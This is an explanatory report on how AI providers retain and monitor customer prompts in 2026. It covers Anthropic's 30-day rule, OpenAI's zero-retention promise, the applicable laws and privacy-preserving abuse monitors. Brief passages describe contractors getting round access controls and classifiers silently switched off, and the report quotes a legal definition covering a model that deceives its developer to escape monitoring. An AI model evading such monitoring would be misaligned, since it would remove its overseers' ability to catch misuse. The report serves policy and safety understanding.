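With identifiers, the provider could detect the same theft much sooner. If the group has 5,000 clinicians who use the system equally, each should trigger a false positive about once in 250 days. Five in one day under a single code would stand out immediately, even without the text. But false positives are not random, and the toxicologist might trigger five on an ordinary day.

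Under ZDR, a provider cannot go back to the text of earlier requests. A count of flagged requests stays at zero if no single request looks suspicious enough to flag, and a careful attacker would try to make sure none does. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing ZDR safeguards evaluate each interaction separately, and it says that people who disguise threats as routine research may become visible only across several interactions. Providers might catch some of these attackers without storing prompts, since Isak and Dressman's monitor, described earlier, caught more attacks than a single-session judge while storing only yes/no marks.

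The more serious loss is the ability to tell the thief from the toxicologist, since either would appear to the provider as one code with five flags. With a 30-day log, the provider could read the five requests and probably tell which it was within minutes. Under OpenAI's ZDR terms, the provider has to block the user or ask the hospital, and the quality of its decision will depend on how good the hospital's records are and how willing the hospital is to share them.

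## What does retention cost customers, and how did they respond in 2026?

Until 9 June 2026, a company with zero data retention (ZDR) at Anthropic could use the generally available Claude models on those terms. That day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, and required 30-day storage of all traffic to both. Some customers refused to use the new models and others pressed for a different design. Anthropic announced a different one on 1 September. Customers objected to what might happen to a stored copy, rather than to an actual leak, and to the work and broken promises that a copy causes even if nobody opens it.

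### What could happen to a stored copy

The law firm from earlier sections sends 200 contracts a day, so a 30-day log holds about 6,000 of them. An intruder with access to that log for 60 days could copy those 6,000 and the 12,000 that arrived during that time. Under ZDR there is no log, so the intruder would have to read contracts while the provider was processing them, which is usually harder than copying files, and would get none of those processed before the break-in.

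The reports on the dispute describe no theft of this kind. The nearest documented event happened in April 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a company document. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that no customer data was exposed. Customers who store files with Anthropic might still worry that the people who got past the controls worked for its suppliers.

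The same risk report disclosed another failure. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic ran the traffic of its human feedback vendors, some 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags, so nobody noticed. Anthropic then searched the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorised testing, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no sign of worrying misuse. Anthropic could cite this episode in favour of retention, because it could check for misuse afterwards only by going back to stored text. But customers rely on logs to know who has read their prompts, so they could cite it against retention, since a safety log at Anthropic stopped recording for eleven months without anyone noticing.

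Retention may harm lawyers, banks and hospitals even if nobody steals the data. In many legal systems, a client can lose the privilege that keeps a document out of court if the lawyer shows it to an outsider. Whether storing it in a provider's log counts as showing it is a legal question, and few firms want to be the test case. The Illinois ARDC, which disciplines lawyers in that state, warns in its guide to AI tools that abuse monitoring logs may contain what a lawyer typed and that human moderators may read them. It considers tools with those logs disabled "generally more appropriate" for sensitive information. The guidance is advisory, but a lawyer who ignored it would have to explain that decision after a leak.

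The guide also points out that when a lawyer uses an application built on an API, the application's supplier controls the retention setting. This mattered more after 9 June, because a supplier could then add Fable 5 to its product and start sending client papers into a 30-day log without the law firm having chosen it. The research firm Forrester similarly warned its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that any vendor might turn on such a model overnight.

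Banks have to protect both their customers' affairs and confidential market information, such as a planned takeover. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, worked with Anthropic on what they would need. Their questions were more about control of the data than the number of days it is kept. They wanted to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data.

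Anthropic's healthcare terms, described in the last section, permit storage, so medical confidentiality is less of an obstacle than some of the coverage implied. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated the problem by reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing such data violates privacy frameworks. A hospital may have good reasons to refuse a 30-day log, such as a promise to its patients, even if the log is lawful.

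Trade secrets raise a different worry, because the company that holds the copy may be able to profit from it. The ARC Prize Foundation runs reasoning tests for AI models, and the tests lose their value if a developer has seen the questions. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 rather than expose its private ones, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had promised not to train on the retained data, but the foundation's purpose is to produce scores that people don't have to take on trust.

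Software companies are in a similar position because Anthropic sells its own programming tool. A commenter in lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, complained that with a coding agent, "all traffic" amounts to the entire codebase. That is a slight exaggeration, since an agent reads only the files it needs, but over a month it may need most of them. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that Anthropic had used a customer's stored prompts to compete with that customer.

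### Costs that arrive without a leak

Other burdens are certain as soon as storage begins. The software supplier from an earlier example serves 500 law firms. If its contracts promise that no outside company stores the firms' documents, it has to change them all before it can offer Fable 5. At two hours for each notice and amendment, that would take 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks of one person's time. These figures are invented, but customers told Anthropic that this kind of work was a large part of their objection. They would also have to apply their internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive data to another company.

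Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, describes confidentiality as a promise it makes to every customer. A company like that has to consider the risk a log poses to its customers as well as to itself, and their security teams may not be satisfied even if its own is.

Vendors' customers also take on some of the work. Forrester advised its clients to treat any vendor that uses Fable 5 as more critical than before, put it through an AI-specific risk assessment, and write explicit data obligations into the contract. A vendor that accepted Anthropic's rule in June could therefore expect questionnaires from its own customers in July.

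The best-documented drawback of retention is that some customers go without the model. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, though it gives no number. A bank that stayed on an older Claude model missed out on whatever better work Fable 5 would have done. Nobody has published an estimate of that loss.

### The rule of 9 June

Anthropic had been planning the change for months. It reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that its leadership had received an internal report on 29 March 2026 on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. On 5 May it added that it had begun "a major project" on retention for certain future models. Customers who read that update had five weeks' warning of a change, but could not tell from it what the change would be.

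Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* stated on launch day that the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the two models, and would do the same for any later Covered Model. Zero data retention (ZDR) would continue for older models. Forrester told its clients that negotiated zero-retention agreements no longer covered traffic to the new models and that there was no opt-out.

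Anthropic changed its wording on staff access soon afterwards. On 9 June it wrote that employees could open a conversation only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request, and that the reviewers' tools prevented copying and export. By July, it gave a flag as one example of a reason for access and no longer mentioned the bar on export. The company therefore promised less in the later version, though the protection may well have remained, since Anthropic refers customers to a separate technical paper for details.

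Customers who already allowed storage did not have to change anything. Customers with ZDR had to turn storage on before they could use Fable 5, and where they did this depended on how they bought the model.

On Anthropic's own platform, customers divide their account into workspaces, each with its own retention setting. An administrator can turn on 30-day retention in one workspace's privacy controls while the others keep ZDR. But Anthropic doesn't offer ZDR in any workspace with access to a Covered Model. A firm that turned on retention in its main workspace would also have started retaining its traffic to older models, so it was better off creating a new workspace for Fable 5 and sending only suitable material there.

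On Amazon Bedrock, a customer had to set its retention mode to "provider_data_share" before it could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under "none" or "default", the models appeared as unavailable and Bedrock blocked any request to them. At launch, the AWS web console had no option for this, so customers had to change the mode through the API. This was inconvenient, but it made customers unlikely to agree to the sharing by accident.

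Turning on the mode did not make Bedrock share traffic to every other model. When a Fable 5 classifier declined a request and the customer had Opus 4.8 answer it instead, AWS did not retain the Opus answer or share it with Anthropic. Bedrock can send a request to another region that has spare capacity, and AWS then stored the retained copy there. A German company that had promised to keep its data in Frankfurt would have had to check that this feature was off.

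### Where the copy was kept

AWS and Anthropic gave different answers about whether the stored text left Amazon. In June, AWS told customers that it shared prompts and outputs from the two models with Anthropic, hence the mode's name. In July, Anthropic wrote that retained data from Bedrock "stays in AWS".

| How the customer bought the model | What a customer with ZDR had to do | Where the 30-day copy was kept |
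|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, direct from Anthropic | Turn on retention for a workspace | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Turn on retention for a workspace | With Anthropic, as of July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Set "provider_data_share" | Shared with Anthropic, according to AWS in June; in AWS, according to Anthropic in July |
| Google Cloud | Turn on retention in Google's settings | In Google Cloud, according to Anthropic in July |
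| Microsoft Foundry | Create a separate Azure subscription | Anthropic's July text does not specify |

The two statements about Bedrock could both be true if the files stayed on Amazon's machines and Anthropic could read them there, or if the companies changed the arrangement between June and July. By late 2026 AWS offered a mode called "aws_review", whose name suggests that Amazon does the reviewing. A bank deciding in June had only the first statement, so it would have had to treat Anthropic as a new holder of its data.

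The two AWS products in the table are also easy to confuse because both appear on an Amazon bill. But Anthropic handles the retained data on one of them, and a purchasing department that had approved only Amazon might not have realised this.

### Reactions over the summer

On 10 June, one day after the launch, Warren (2026) reported in The Verge article *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* that Microsoft was keeping Fable 5 from its own staff. The model was missing from the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, though other Claude models were still available there. Microsoft's lawyers were studying the new terms and worried mainly about customer data and confidential information. Warren relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft did not comment before publication. The lawyers' eventual decision is not public.

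At the same time, Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to customers through GitHub Copilot and Foundry. The two positions are compatible because a customer that chooses Fable 5 risks its own material, whereas a Microsoft employee might paste in material that belongs to someone else.

On 12 June, a US government order forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July, and the retention rule was still in force when it did. Any sales Anthropic lost in June are hard to attribute to the rule, because the models were unavailable for most of the month.

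Forrester also noted that the 30-day window matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence of a link, because the order concerned access to models before release, not customers' prompts, and OpenAI had been keeping API data for 30 days since 2023.

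Not all customers objected. Anthropic's launch page carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. In September, Stripe also endorsed the replacement system because it would let Stripe keep conversation logs in its own AWS account. Anthropic selected these statements, so they aren't evidence of how common such support was. Stripe's two endorsements do show that a company can approve of the monitoring and still prefer to hold the data itself.

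In the risk report it published on 14 August, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular" with customers used to zero retention. In the rest of the passage, quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still considered the rule essential. Customers had already been complaining for two months, and five days after the report was published, Anthropic's main competitor announced that it would not follow.

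### OpenAI's promise and Anthropic's change of course

On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. Without naming Anthropic, it said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), an automated system meant to find misuse across requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. The trade publication Channel Insider called the move a "competitive wedge" in *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

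OpenAI made the promise while PSP was still in testing with early customers, so for the time being it was accepting a blind spot between requests, which Anthropic had refused to do. The promise covered only eligible customers, and OpenAI's separate terms still let it withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, as the last section explained.

The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was preparing to relax its own rule. Businesses would still have to keep their traffic for 30 days, but could keep it on their own cloud infrastructure, according to a wire story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The story's source said that the plan had been in development for months, with more than 100 customers involved. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, then confirmed the plan, according to it-daily's *Response to customer criticism*.

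Anthropic formally announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. EFS would scan content held in the customer's storage and send any flags to the customer's own staff. Anthropic would not charge for it, but the cloud company would bill the customer for the storage. EFS was not ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

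The 30-day record remained compulsory for everyone without an exemption, and Anthropic's offer of interim ZDR did not include Mythos. Some headlines overstated the change. Willing's article reported that Anthropic was dropping the requirement for both Mythos and Fable 5.1. The Stack more accurately reported that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor but could choose where.

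Under the interim terms on Anthropic's policy page, customers could use ZDR only for their own internal business applications and only for a limited time, as a step towards EFS. Anthropic or the cloud provider would contact those who qualified, and others could fill in a form. As with ordinary ZDR, the classifiers would keep running, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it designated both as Covered Models, so the 30-day retention minimum applied to them by default. It also extended the interim ZDR offer to Fable 5.2. An early version of EFS followed on 23 November. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz called the system a "stark change" from the June policy but noted that customers must still keep the text for 30 days.

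### Safety, customer pressure or competition?

There is good evidence that Anthropic had a safety reason for the June rule. Its leadership received the internal report ten weeks before the launch, and the company went ahead even though it expected to lose business. According to a summary on ai.rud.is, the risk report said that attackers had used stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. The summary doesn't include the number of attacks or how many days of traffic Anthropic needed to catch them.

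The rule may also have benefited Anthropic commercially, because stored traffic could help it notice competitors distilling its models. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety problem because a distilled copy may lack safeguards, but preventing it also protects Anthropic's sales.

Customer pressure best explains the design of EFS. Anthropic kept the 30-day record, as one would expect if it still believed it needed the history, and changed the part that banks and law firms had objected to. Wells Fargo, which took part in the consultation, said the system "gives us exactly what we asked for", with logs in an environment and under keys that the bank manages. OpenAI's announcement can't have prompted this design if the work had already been going on for months.

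The interim exemption is harder to explain on safety grounds. From 1 September until the first release of EFS, eligible customers could use Fable for 12 weeks without either Anthropic or the customer having to keep a record for monitoring. Restricting the offer to internal applications kept out anonymous end users, who are probably the greater risk. But it did nothing about stolen keys, and a company with thousands of employees is an obvious target for key theft. Anthropic gave up its record for these customers even though protecting them had been one of its better arguments for keeping one. It cited no new safety finding to justify this and said it wanted a smooth transition.

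Competition is a likely reason for the exemption, which came 13 days after OpenAI's promise, but no document proves this. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-management company Box, had recently predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would have to change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, which reported his remark, called the June rule "a big unforced error". That judgement leaves out the safety case, but it probably describes how the rule looked to a buyer who could get ZDR elsewhere.

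Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted on 1 September that many expected the company to file the paperwork that month, and concluded that it was doing many new things to keep customers. Other measures included a 75% cut in the price of re-reading text that Claude had already processed, and classifiers that interrupted less often. The offering, the largest in history, took place on 19 November, four days before EFS appeared. The coming share sale can at most explain the timing of the retreat. A company preparing to sell shares would want banks as customers and no open quarrel with them, but Anthropic would have wanted the same in June, when it introduced the rule.

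Anthropic changed prices, classifiers and retention together, so even its own sales figures might not show which change mattered most. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the classifier interruptions. Such customers might have left regardless of Anthropic's retention policy.

### Who gained no exemption

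The interim offer excluded approved Mythos customers, so they have the least choice about whether their material is stored. They also have some of the most sensitive material, since they include security specialists and life scientists whose prompts may describe unpatched flaws or unpublished research. Anthropic has a reason to be stricter with them, because Mythos has fewer restrictions than Fable and can do more damage if misused.

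Because of the limit to internal applications, the hospital group described earlier could, if it qualified, use Fable 5.2 under ZDR for its doctors but not for its patient chatbot. The supplier with 500 law firms would need separate terms with Anthropic, which lets certain products offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers. A two-lawyer practice that buys such a tool depends on its supplier to negotiate those terms, and may never find out whether it did.

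Businesses that do not qualify can use Fable 5.2 with the 30-day log or stay on an older model. Anthropic does not define "eligible" in its policy, so a small company cannot tell in advance whether it is worth applying.

Individual users gained nothing from either company. Anthropic already stored the conversations of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, so the June rule changed nothing for them and the September exemption did not apply. Axios reported that OpenAI's promise also excluded its Free, Go, Plus and Pro users. A solicitor who pastes a client's contract into a personal account has less protection than they would have had using the firm's API on the day the dispute began.

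## What does the law require providers to keep, delete or report?

European privacy law pushes providers to delete customer content once they no longer need it. American law requires them to report and keep certain material, and a US court can suspend deletion altogether, as one did to OpenAI for part of 2025. None of the statutes discussed here requires providers to check API traffic for general misuse or sets a 30-day retention window. Those statutes therefore did not require Anthropic's 2026 rule.

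### Deletion under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. A hospital's discharge letter contains a lot of personal data, but a merger agreement may contain little beyond the names of directors and lawyers, so the GDPR does almost nothing to protect the price of the deal.

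Article 5 sets out the principles that matter most for an abuse monitoring log. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation restricts the company to the data it needs for those purposes. Storage limitation bars it from keeping the data in identifiable form longer than the purposes require.

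If a provider stores a hospital's letters to look for misuse, purpose limitation would make it hard to justify using the same log to train a model. Keeping the full text would also be hard to defend under data minimisation if a few yes/no marks per session, like those in Isak and Dressman's monitor, would work nearly as well. For storage limitation, the GDPR sets no number of days, but the company responsible must be able to show that its retention period is necessary. The best evidence would be a comparison of shorter and longer periods, which no provider has published. A company that breaks these principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

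The GDPR does not forbid abuse monitoring. A company may process personal data for a "legitimate interest" of its own unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it, and the regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. The rules for health data are stricter. Article 9 bans its use unless a listed exception applies, and a company's legitimate interest is not on the list. A provider that reads flagged discharge letters for its own purposes, rather than its customer's, would need another basis, such as the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that allows it.

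### Whose purpose does the monitoring serve?

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a doctor asks a model to summarize a discharge letter, the hospital is the controller and the provider is its processor. But the provider may then check the letter to see whether anyone has broken its own usage policy. The hospital didn't write that policy and may not want the check.

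Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of some processing counts as the controller for that processing. The same company can therefore be a processor when it writes the summary and a controller when its staff review the letter.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, published guidelines on these roles in 2021. Under them, a processor may choose technical details such as the software, but only the controller may decide such things as which data to process, for how long, and who has access. A provider that imposes a 30-day period and picks its own reviewers looks like a controller on that test. Anthropic's June rule is a stronger example than most, because some of the customers it affected had already negotiated zero data retention (ZDR).

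Providers can reasonably argue that a customer who signs a contract that includes monitoring has instructed them to monitor. The Board accepts that a processor can offer a standard service on terms it drafted itself. The GDPR also requires processors to keep data secure, and detecting a stolen key protects the customer's own data. The security argument is much stronger for stolen keys than for a rule against certain questions, which mainly protects other people and the provider.

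Providers' standard data-processing agreements generally describe the provider as a processor. OpenAI's business contract also permits it to use customer content to enforce its policies, and the description is doubtful for that use. Regulators look at what a company actually does, so the contract's label doesn't settle whether the company is a processor.

If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal basis and normally has to inform the people whose data it holds, including patients who have never heard of it. The hospital also needs a lawful reason to disclose the letters to the provider. If the provider is only a processor, the hospital is responsible for the monitoring and should be able to order the provider to delete the log. The Board's guidelines don't discuss abuse monitoring of AI traffic, so a careful hospital would ask its provider to state in writing which role it takes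 when a person opens a flagged letter.

### Reporting child abuse material

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The duty covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public over a network, a definition that AI API providers appear to meet.

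Section 2258A expressly does not require providers to monitor customers or scan their content. OpenAI's scanning of uploaded images is therefore voluntary under this statute, but once the company knows that an image is apparent abuse material, it must report it.

A provider that files a report must also preserve the evidence. US Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) lengthened the required preservation period from 90 days to one year, and it allows a provider to keep the material longer to help prevent child exploitation. The duty covers the contents of the report and anything mixed in with them, but not the customer's other traffic. Zero data retention (ZDR) terms can't shorten the period. If a provider mistakenly reports a doctor's photograph of an injured child, it must preserve the photograph even if the hospital asks the provider to delete it.

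The same Act extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and to the enticement of minors, which are more likely than abuse images to appear in written prompts. It also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For a repeat failure, large services can now be fined up to $1 million.

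These duties depend on what the provider knows, so a provider that neither scans nor stores traffic might never learn of anything it had to report.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, a safety law for the most advanced models, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both require developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident". SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

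Few cases of API abuse would meet the definition. It covers deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or from a loss of control over the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Finally, it covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For this last category, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

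On the published facts, neither law would have required Anthropic to report even the espionage campaign it detected in September 2025, because people directed the campaign and Anthropic reported no deaths and no damage close to a billion dollars. A criminal could also use a stolen API key for a month without causing a reportable incident.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differ mainly in timing. The California text is an unofficial copy from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

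| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Contents of the report | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved the developer's internal use | The same |

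A report doesn't have to include prompts or outputs, so a provider that stores no customer content could still file one, perhaps using facts from a victim, the police or the customer. Finding out that there is something to report is harder than filing the report.

Suppose a classifier blocks several requests about growing a dangerous microbe, and the provider keeps only a harm category and a severity score. Two weeks later, health officials announce an outbreak that has made hundreds of people seriously ill. The provider may have enough information to suspect a connection but not to confirm one. In New York, it would have to decide whether its suspicion amounted to a reasonable belief. If it did, the provider would have 72 hours to report. Both laws let developers amend a report, so it could file a short one and add evidence from the customer later. With a 30-day log, its staff could check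 the same afternoon by reading the blocked requests and any related ones the classifier had let through.

The duty to report also falls on the company that trained the model, which may not hold the log. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock and the text stays with Amazon, Anthropic must make the report. Neither law requires a cloud company to pass on what it finds in another developer's traffic.

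Like the child abuse statute, these laws tie the duty to report to what the company knows, which could give a company a reason not to look for incidents. They partly correct for this by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

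Individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws in California and New York. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. The summaries may give outsiders a first official count of very serious incidents, but they won't show how much ordinary misuse providers catch.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted records of ChatGPT's outputs as evidence that it reproduces their articles, and OpenAI was routinely deleting some of those records.

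At a hearing in January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations". The publishers renewed their request, and on 13 May Wang (2025) noted in *Order* that OpenAI still had not said whether it would save such data without being told to. Wang directed OpenAI to keep and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

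OpenAI explained to customers whom this affected:

| Service | Did OpenAI have to keep content due for deletion? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without ZDR | Yes |
| API endpoints under ZDR | No, because OpenAI stored nothing |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No, as the court clarified on 27 May |
| ChatGPT Edu | No |

ZDR customers had stronger protection than Enterprise customers because their traffic left no copy to preserve, whereas the court chose to exempt Enterprise and could have decided otherwise. That reasoning wouldn't cover batches or uploaded files, which OpenAI stores even for customers with ZDR.

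OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. Its objection of 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), called the order sweeping and unprecedented and argued that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some ChatGPT users would want to delete their chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright. This inference fits the API badly, because a law firm's contracts, for example, drop out of the log automatically after 30 days, whether or not the firm has anything to hide.

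The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty as of 26 September, after 136 days. Without ZDR, the law firm from earlier sections would by then have had about 27,200 expired contracts in the separate store, at 200 contracts a day.

OpenAI also had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The agreement gives no reason for this exception, but the exception removed the most obvious conflict with the GDPR, under which a foreign court's order alone is not sufficient grounds for handing over personal data. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the remaining data and that it would not turn the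 data over "at this time".

For one group of customers, OpenAI agreed to keep saving outputs with no end date. These were accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains the publishers had named, and the agreement applied wherever the requests came from. Most of the domains are small news sites, but the list includes the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the social network Parler. These businesses' data was no longer deleted as normal because of a lawsuit between other companies.

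### Twenty million chats, then 88 million more

OpenAI has also had to hand data over, which is more intrusive than preserving it. The publishers sought a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, all from consumer chats rather than API traffic. OpenAI had proposed the sample, but then wanted to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

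OpenAI's November *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called the order to produce all 20 million conversations one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal court had ever required. OpenAI argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim of word-for-word copying. But a court needs the other conversations too if it wants to know how often ChatGPT copies articles, so the small share doesn't by itself show that the order was excessive. Without the full set, the publishers would also have had to trust OpenAI's search for relevant conversations.

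Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that part of the reasoning was that users had voluntarily submitted their chats to OpenAI. A future court might find this reasoning harder to apply to API traffic, because the patient in a discharge letter and the other side in a merger submitted nothing and may not know that an AI company has the text. Removing names would also protect them less than it protects a casual ChatGPT user, since anyone in the industry might recognise the merger from its terms.

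In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The order, quoted in the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required the two sides to agree on a way to remove identifying details. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

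In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools that could search for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. One possible penalty would bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order, Moreno (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. On 2 November Rijo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

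OpenAI resisted at nearly every stage and mostly lost, so a provider's sincere promise to delete stored text is not enough to protect it from a court. OpenAI's policy did make an exception for legal requirements, but such an exception seldom affects customers unless someone sues the provider.

A customer that keeps its own log can also receive a court order for it, but the demand then goes directly to the customer. A law firm can argue that a document is privileged and show why. OpenAI would have trouble making that argument for any one firm, because it holds the papers of thousands of firms it knows little about.

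### Where these laws are silent

A US service must preserve reported child abuse material for a year. California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years. Both states also give large developers 30 days to publish a material change to their safety frameworks. None of these provisions sets a minimum or maximum retention period for ordinary prompts and outputs, so the common 30-day window does not come from them.

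The laws also do not settle whether a provider should examine traffic for fraud, hacking or other general misuse. Section 2258A expressly imposes no duty to search, even for child abuse material. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to have a method of identifying critical incidents but let them choose the method. The GDPR limits what a provider may do with personal data when it monitors traffic, but does not require it to monitor for misuse of its models.

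A provider can, however, turn its own policy into a legal duty. If a large developer's published framework committed it to keeping traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, California's SB 53 would require it to do so until it changed the framework and published its reasons. A commitment to monitor without storing text would be binding in the same way. Customers and regulators could rely on either commitment more than on a help page, which a company can rewrite overnight. For European customers, the company would still have to justify the retention period under the GDPR, because a commitment under California law doesn't make the retention necessary.

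## Can software look for misuse across requests without provider staff reading them?

Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI both began offering such monitoring to businesses in the autumn of 2026. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP), software compares a customer's requests over time and sends the provider a short signal that contains no customer text. But the software still has to read the prompts, presumably on machines that the provider or a cloud company controls. Customers can often check where the stored copy of their prompts is and who holds its encryption key, but they have to trust the provider about most of what happens once the software opens that copy. OpenAI is testing a way to reduce how much customers must take on trust, called Private Inference, but only with a few customers so far.

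### Clio, an earlier approach

By December 2024, Anthropic had a tool called Clio for studying traffic in bulk. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few users, and the model describes each remaining group. An analyst might learn that thousands of people want help with cover letters without reading any of their conversations. Clio also detected a network of accounts producing search-engine spam from similarly built prompts, although no single conversation revealed the network.

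Clio suits abuse that many accounts commit in the same way. Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it can also hide a lone attacker. Because a description of a group doesn't identify the accounts to ban, a few authorised employees could trace groups back to accounts in safety investigations. Anthropic later used Clio for research too, including its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. It left customers with zero data retention (ZDR) out of Clio's analysis. EFS and PSP are meant for these customers, and they can report on a single customer's traffic.

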